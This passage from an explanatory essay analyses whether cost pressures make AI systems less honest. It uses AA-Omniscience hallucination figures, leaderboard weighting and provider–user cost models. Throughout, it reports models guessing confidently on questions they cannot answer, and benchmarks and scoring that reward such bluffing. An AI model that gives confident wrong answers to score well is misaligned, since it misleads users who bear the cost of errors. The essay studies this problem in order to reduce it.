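If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 7% when the reviewer always checks, 12% when they check half the time and 27% when they check a fifth of the time. An organisation can estimate how often reviewers check (s) by planting known errors among the cases. It can also hide the model's answer until the reviewer has reached a decision. Hiding the answer is worthwhile for a reviewer who would otherwise check only half the time, as long as it less than doubles the cost of the review.

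## Do cost pressures make AI systems less honest?

The break-even rules in the previous section assume that whoever pays for the compute also bears the cost of errors. With a consumer chatbot, the provider pays for the compute and the user bears most of the harm from a wrong answer. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in September 2025 that providers in this position will keep choosing confident answers. The article, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, rests on two premises:

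- A model has to evaluate many candidate answers to estimate how uncertain it is, which takes far more compute than writing one answer.
- Consumers dislike "I don't know" and will leave a chatbot that says it often.

Xing concludes that providers will favour fast, confident answers because confidence estimates cost money and abstaining can drive users away. Either premise alone would create some pressure in that direction. Showing that the estimates are cheap would therefore weaken Xing's conclusion without refuting it, since providers could still lose users by abstaining.

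### Does honesty need compute?

On 5 September, before Xing's article came out, OpenAI wrote in its post on hallucination that being "calibrated" requires "much less computation than being accurate". OpenAI compares calibration with accuracy, while Xing compares a system that estimates its uncertainty with one that just answers, so their views are less opposed than they look.

Both claims can be true of the same question. Suppose a model's answer costs 1.4 cents, estimating its confidence from ten samples costs 14 cents, and finding the right answer would take $5 of reasoning and searching. The confidence estimate then costs ten times as much as a single answer, but about a thirty-sixth as much as finding the right answer. OpenAI's sentence doesn't specify whether it means computation in training or for each question. It covers calibration but not the ranking that selective answering also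 needs.

Xing's first premise, that a system must generate many answers, fits semantic entropy with ten samples fairly well, but other methods need far fewer. Del and colleagues got better results from two samples combined with stated confidence than from eight samples with either signal alone. Zhang and colleagues' probes, and models trained with TruthRL, matched or beat ten-sample semantic entropy with a single call. The premise is more plausible for unfamiliar kinds of question, where probes often fail, but even there it is too strong.

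People often make two other claims alongside this one. The first is that cheap models are less honest than expensive ones, which we can test by comparing models. The second is that firms choose less honesty to save money, which requires evidence about their decisions. A cheap model could be honest even if its maker cared only about costs, and an expensive model could bluff because bluffing improves benchmark scores.

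### Are cheap models less honest?

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models being tested have no search tool, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

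Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and so had a net score above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. The table shows four of the models, with wrong answers, coverage and risk calculated from the published figures. Coverage leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk | Net score |
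|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 67% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 38% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 88% | 56% | −10 |

Artificial Analysis also recorded the cost of running each model through the test, including reasoning tokens. Models that cost more tended to score higher, and the paper concludes that greater factual reliability often requires spending more. But this link may reflect only differences in knowledge, not honesty, because the net score gives a point for every right answer and larger models, which usually cost more to run, have more factual knowledge. The same paper found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

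Haiku, a small and cheap model, is the clearest exception. It had a higher net score than GPT-5 at high effort, which cost substantially more to run. The developer seems to have mattered more than the price. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic models had the three lowest hallucination rates, with Haiku's rate lower than those of the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. GPT-5, which OpenAI sold in the same market at the same time, had a rate of 81%.

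Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 58% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5, so its low hallucination rate doesn't make its answers more trustworthy. If each right answer earns a point, Haiku scores higher than GPT-5 only when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points. At that penalty, both models score below zero, so a user would do better with no answers.

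Haiku looks much better if the questions it leaves unanswered go to a search tool, which is how Artificial Analysis suggests using such models. Suppose each unanswered question is worth half a point, because a search often finds the answer. Haiku leaves about 60 questions in a hundred unanswered and GPT-5 about 12, so Haiku's score becomes roughly 24 and GPT-5's roughly −4. These scores ignore the price of the searches. At a cent each, the searches would add 60 cents per hundred questions for Haiku and 12 cents for GPT-5.

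These risks are much higher than users would see on ordinary questions, because the question writers removed the easy ones. The test also covers only English, and GPT-5's role in writing the questions may have affected the results of OpenAI's models. But these limitations don't explain why a cheap model guessed so much less than an expensive one.

### What is a low hallucination rate worth?

The newest results also show a difference between knowing more and guessing less. Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest net score. The model got 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it did not get right (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

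A model can become more reliable while its hallucination rate rises. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43. It gave 24 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus, and its risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell from 46% to 26%. But its hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, and those fell from 64% to 33% of the total. The model probably had partial knowledge of some of the remaining questions, which makes a wrong answer harder to recognise.

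LFM3-1.7B, at the other extreme, is a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that the model fits into about a gigabyte of memory when compressed. Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* lists its average price as 5 cents per million tokens, less than a hundredth of Fable 5.2's input price. Its hallucination rate of 8% is not far above the 4% of the two Gemini 4 models, so low rates occur in both very small and very large models.

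What that 8% means for a user depends on how many questions the model gets right. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, then wrong answers are h(1 − a) of all questions, and

risk = h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

For a hallucination rate of 8%, this gives:

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 13% | 60% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 17% | 42% |
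| 35% | 5.2% | 40% | 13% |

A model with this hallucination rate would need to answer about 35% of the questions correctly to match Fable 5.2's risk of 13%. That is unlikely for a model this small on such hard questions. At 5% accuracy, it would rarely answer, and most of its answers would be wrong. It would be useful for deciding when to search or call a larger model, but not as a source of facts.

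An earlier Liquid AI model shows how much of this behaviour comes from training. In May 2026, Liquid AI released LFM2.5-8B-A1B after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention on questions beyond the model's reliable knowledge. The company compared it with its predecessor and with other small models on the original AA-Omniscience test. The wrong answers and risk here are calculated from its figures:

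| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B (predecessor) | 7.3% | 85.8% | 93% | 92% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.7% | 33.4% | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 58.8% | 64% | 88% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | 9.4% | 84.9% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.8% | 69.9% | 86% | 79% |

The new model gave 52 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than its predecessor and slightly more right ones. Not all of this came from the abstention training, since Liquid AI also trained it on three times as much text and made it write a reasoning trace before every answer. The longer output also took more compute at inference.

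The other small models mostly guessed. OpenAI is right that a small model can identify questions it can't answer more easily than a larger one, but this doesn't happen automatically. Even after the training, four out of five of LFM2.5's answers were wrong. The share was about the same for the Qwen model, which abstained much less but answered more questions correctly. Cheap models are not always more likely to guess, but their answers to difficult factual questions are usually less reliable.

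### What do scoreboards reward?

OpenAI's explanation for why models guess has little to do with the cost of compute. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in the 2025 paper behind its post (a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026) that most benchmarks reward guessing, for the same reason that accuracy-only training does. Developers who compare models by these scores would therefore tend to prefer versions that guess, even if a perfect confidence estimate took no compute.

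OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this while hundreds of popular tests still measure accuracy alone. If a more cautious version of a model loses 2 points on each of 100 accuracy tests and gains 50 on one hallucination test, its average still falls by about 1.5 points. OpenAI wants the main tests to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

The incentive is less of a problem where someone can easily check an attempt. Artificial Analysis notes in its announcement that an attempt that might not work can still be useful in programming, but that a model should never make up a fact. If a failed program wastes only the time it takes to run the tests, an accuracy-only score matches what the user wants.

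Some widely followed leaderboards have begun to reward models for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index for comparing models that now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, calculated as one minus the hallucination rate. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions that also counts for 10% of the index, models have to give a confidence score and only the answer is graded.

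The new formula also creates odd incentives. The table applies the current weights to three sets of results, the first two from the earlier version of the test. Each row gives the model's points out of 15, then the change if it answered one more question in a hundred instead of abstaining.

| Results resembling | Right, wrong, other | Points | One more right answer | One more wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
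|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 9, 33, 58 | 4.09 | +0.08 | −0.05 | 41% confidence |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39, 49, 12 | 4.88 | +0.03 | −0.08 | 71% confidence |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79, 12, 9 | 10.04 | −0.04 | −0.24 | Never |

For a model like Fable 5.2, one more right answer slightly lowers the total. The hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% because the 12 wrong answers are then divided by 20 questions the model did not get right, instead of 21. A program that refused every question would score 5 points, slightly more than GPT-5's old results would. Using the net score instead would fix both problems. A refusal would score zero, and guessing would raise the expected score whenever the model was more than 50% confident. A larger penalty for wrong answers would raise that threshold.

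### Do users punish "I don't know"?

Xing's second premise is about whether users leave, which is different from whether they like a particular reply. People may prefer a confident answer to an abstention when they see the two side by side, yet stay with a service because it rarely misleads them. They may also praise an honest assistant but switch to one that always answers. The best test would be to give randomly chosen users a chatbot with a stricter threshold and see how many still use it months later.

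The studies covered earlier don't measure this. Zheng and colleagues found that users were more satisfied after clarifying questions, which suggests that users don't always want the fastest confident reply. But that finding may not apply to "I don't know", which, unlike a clarifying question, doesn't lead to an answer.

Providers' behaviour is better evidence that a consumer product can abstain and remain commercially viable. OpenAI released a model that declined about half the questions on SimpleQA, and Anthropic's Haiku left even more unanswered on AA-Omniscience. Both tests use hard questions, so ordinary users would see far fewer abstentions. A provider could therefore make its model much more cautious about obscure facts while barely changing most conversations.

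### Conduct and motive

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a cost-saving measure: ChatGPT would switch users to a mini version once they reached their usage limit. Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA indicate the likely effect on honesty. With a short reasoning trace, GPT-5 answered about 15% of questions wrongly and GPT-5 mini about 41%. The mini version in ChatGPT may have behaved differently from the one they tested, but users probably got more wrong answers after the switch.

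It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI set the limit to save compute, but not that it wanted the cheaper model to bluff. A provider that chooses a small model for its price may accept more errors as a side effect. The third claim would have stronger support if a provider had a cheap way to make that model abstain, knew that it worked, and declined to use it because users would ask fewer questions.

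Saving compute doesn't always increase wrong answers, either. In the same experiment, removing the short trace roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's wrong answers but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about two fifths.

Other savings are harder for a customer to see. A provider can compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, or serve a different model under the same name. Either change can alter how often the system answers and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A threshold set on the original model may no longer keep risk below the customer's limit, just as Salem and colleagues' threshold failed when they changed the prompt. Customers can detect this by regularly running a fixed set of questions with known answers and comparing coverage and risk with earlier results. A sudden change would show that the service had changed, but not why, since a software fault can have the same effect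 as deliberate cost-cutting.

The way a provider charges also matters. A company that sells tokens to developers earns more when they buy extra samples or longer traces, so it has no reason to discourage careful use. Under a subscription, each added sample reduces the provider's profit. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 30 questions a day. At 1.4 cents each, 900 answers cost $12.60. Two samples per question would cost $25.20, more than the subscription, and ten would cost $126. These figures are based on list prices, which overstate the provider's own costs. A free service has even less money for extra samples. A probe or abstention training would add almost nothing to the provider's monthly costs, so a subscription discourages repeated sampling much more than honesty in general.

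### When the provider pays and the user bears the error

The provider's threshold can be too lenient even when measuring confidence costs nothing. Suppose a customer is worth $240 a year to the provider. The customer notices a quarter of wrong answers and has a 0.5% chance of leaving each time they notice one, so a wrong answer costs the provider 30 cents on average. The customer notices every abstention and has a 0.1% chance of leaving after each one, so an abstention costs the provider 24 cents on average.

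With these figures, the provider does best to answer unless the chance of error is above 80% (24/30). If an error costs the user $10 and an abstention costs them $1, the user is better off with an abstention when the chance of error is above 10%. Between 10% and 80%, the provider therefore prefers a confident answer that the user would rather not get. If the user noticed every error, the provider's threshold would fall to 20%. Making errors easier to spot, for example by linking each statement to a source, could therefore improve honesty more than cheaper compute would.

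The same gap discourages spending on better answers. In the earlier example, sampling costs 9 cents per question and prevents two errors in a hundred. Over a hundred questions, it costs $9 and saves the user $20, but it saves the provider only 60 cents in lost business. A provider that bears only part of the harm will underinvest, even if it is acting in good faith. If it bears 5% of the cost of each error, sampling pays for itself only when an error does at least $90 of harm, compared with $4.50 if the provider bore the full cost.

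Charging users for the extra compute can solve this. Effort settings already do so in part, since a developer who chooses a longer trace pays for its tokens. But more effort sometimes produces more wrong answers, as the SimpleQA results showed, so providers would have to publish coverage and risk at each setting for buyers to know what they are paying for.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

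Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of the running example fell that fast, in a year a single answer would drop from 1.4 cents to about 0.11 cents, and ten samples would drop from 14 cents to about 1.1 cents, still ten times the cost of one.

Whether the ratio or the amount matters depends on what the provider is comparing. If each error costs a user a fixed sum, only the amount matters to that user. Suppose ten samples prevent two more errors per hundred questions than one sample does. At the old price, the extra samples are worth buying only if an error costs more than $6.30, but at the new price that threshold falls to about 48 cents. Falling prices would therefore make careful answering worthwhile for many more everyday questions.

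For a provider competing on price, the relative cost of extra samples matters more than the absolute cost. A rival that takes one sample per question instead of ten can still handle ten times as many questions for the same money. Providers can also spend the savings from cheaper compute on something other than extra samples. Epoch AI's figure describes the cost of a fixed level of performance, but many users switch to newer, stronger models. The flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI both cost $40 per million output tokens, so users who always choose the latest model get better answers from cheaper compute, but not necessarily cheaper samples.

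### Contracts, liability and scoring

A contract can give the provider the same incentives as the user. Suppose a business pays 10 cents for every right answer, pays nothing for an abstention and charges the provider 90 cents for every wrong answer. The provider then earns most by answering only when it is more than 90% confident, by the threshold rule given earlier. The provider also gains from any method of estimating confidence that costs less than the penalties it avoids. A simpler contract could set a maximum risk, but it would also need a minimum coverage, because a system that never answers makes no errors.

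To charge a provider for wrong answers, a business has to find them, and it can't afford to spend $5 checking every 10-cent answer. It could check one answer in 50 at random and charge $45 for each error it finds, which gives the provider the same average penalty as charging 90 cents for every error. But the checks would still add 10 cents per answer, doubling the cost of the service. These contracts make most sense where errors are expensive or come to light without checks, as when a customer returns a part that the system wrongly said would fit.

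Liability works without a contract, but only when an injured person discovers the error, connects it to the AI system and brings a claim. In the medical example earlier, there was one claim for every 1,500 errors. Wrong answers from a general chatbot usually do less damage than a misdiagnosis and would probably lead to even fewer claims, so the provider would pay for only a tiny part of the harm. Where liability is strict and claims are common, it can lead providers to abstain more often than users would like, because a patient may sue over a false reassurance but is much less likely to sue over a correct answer that the system withheld.
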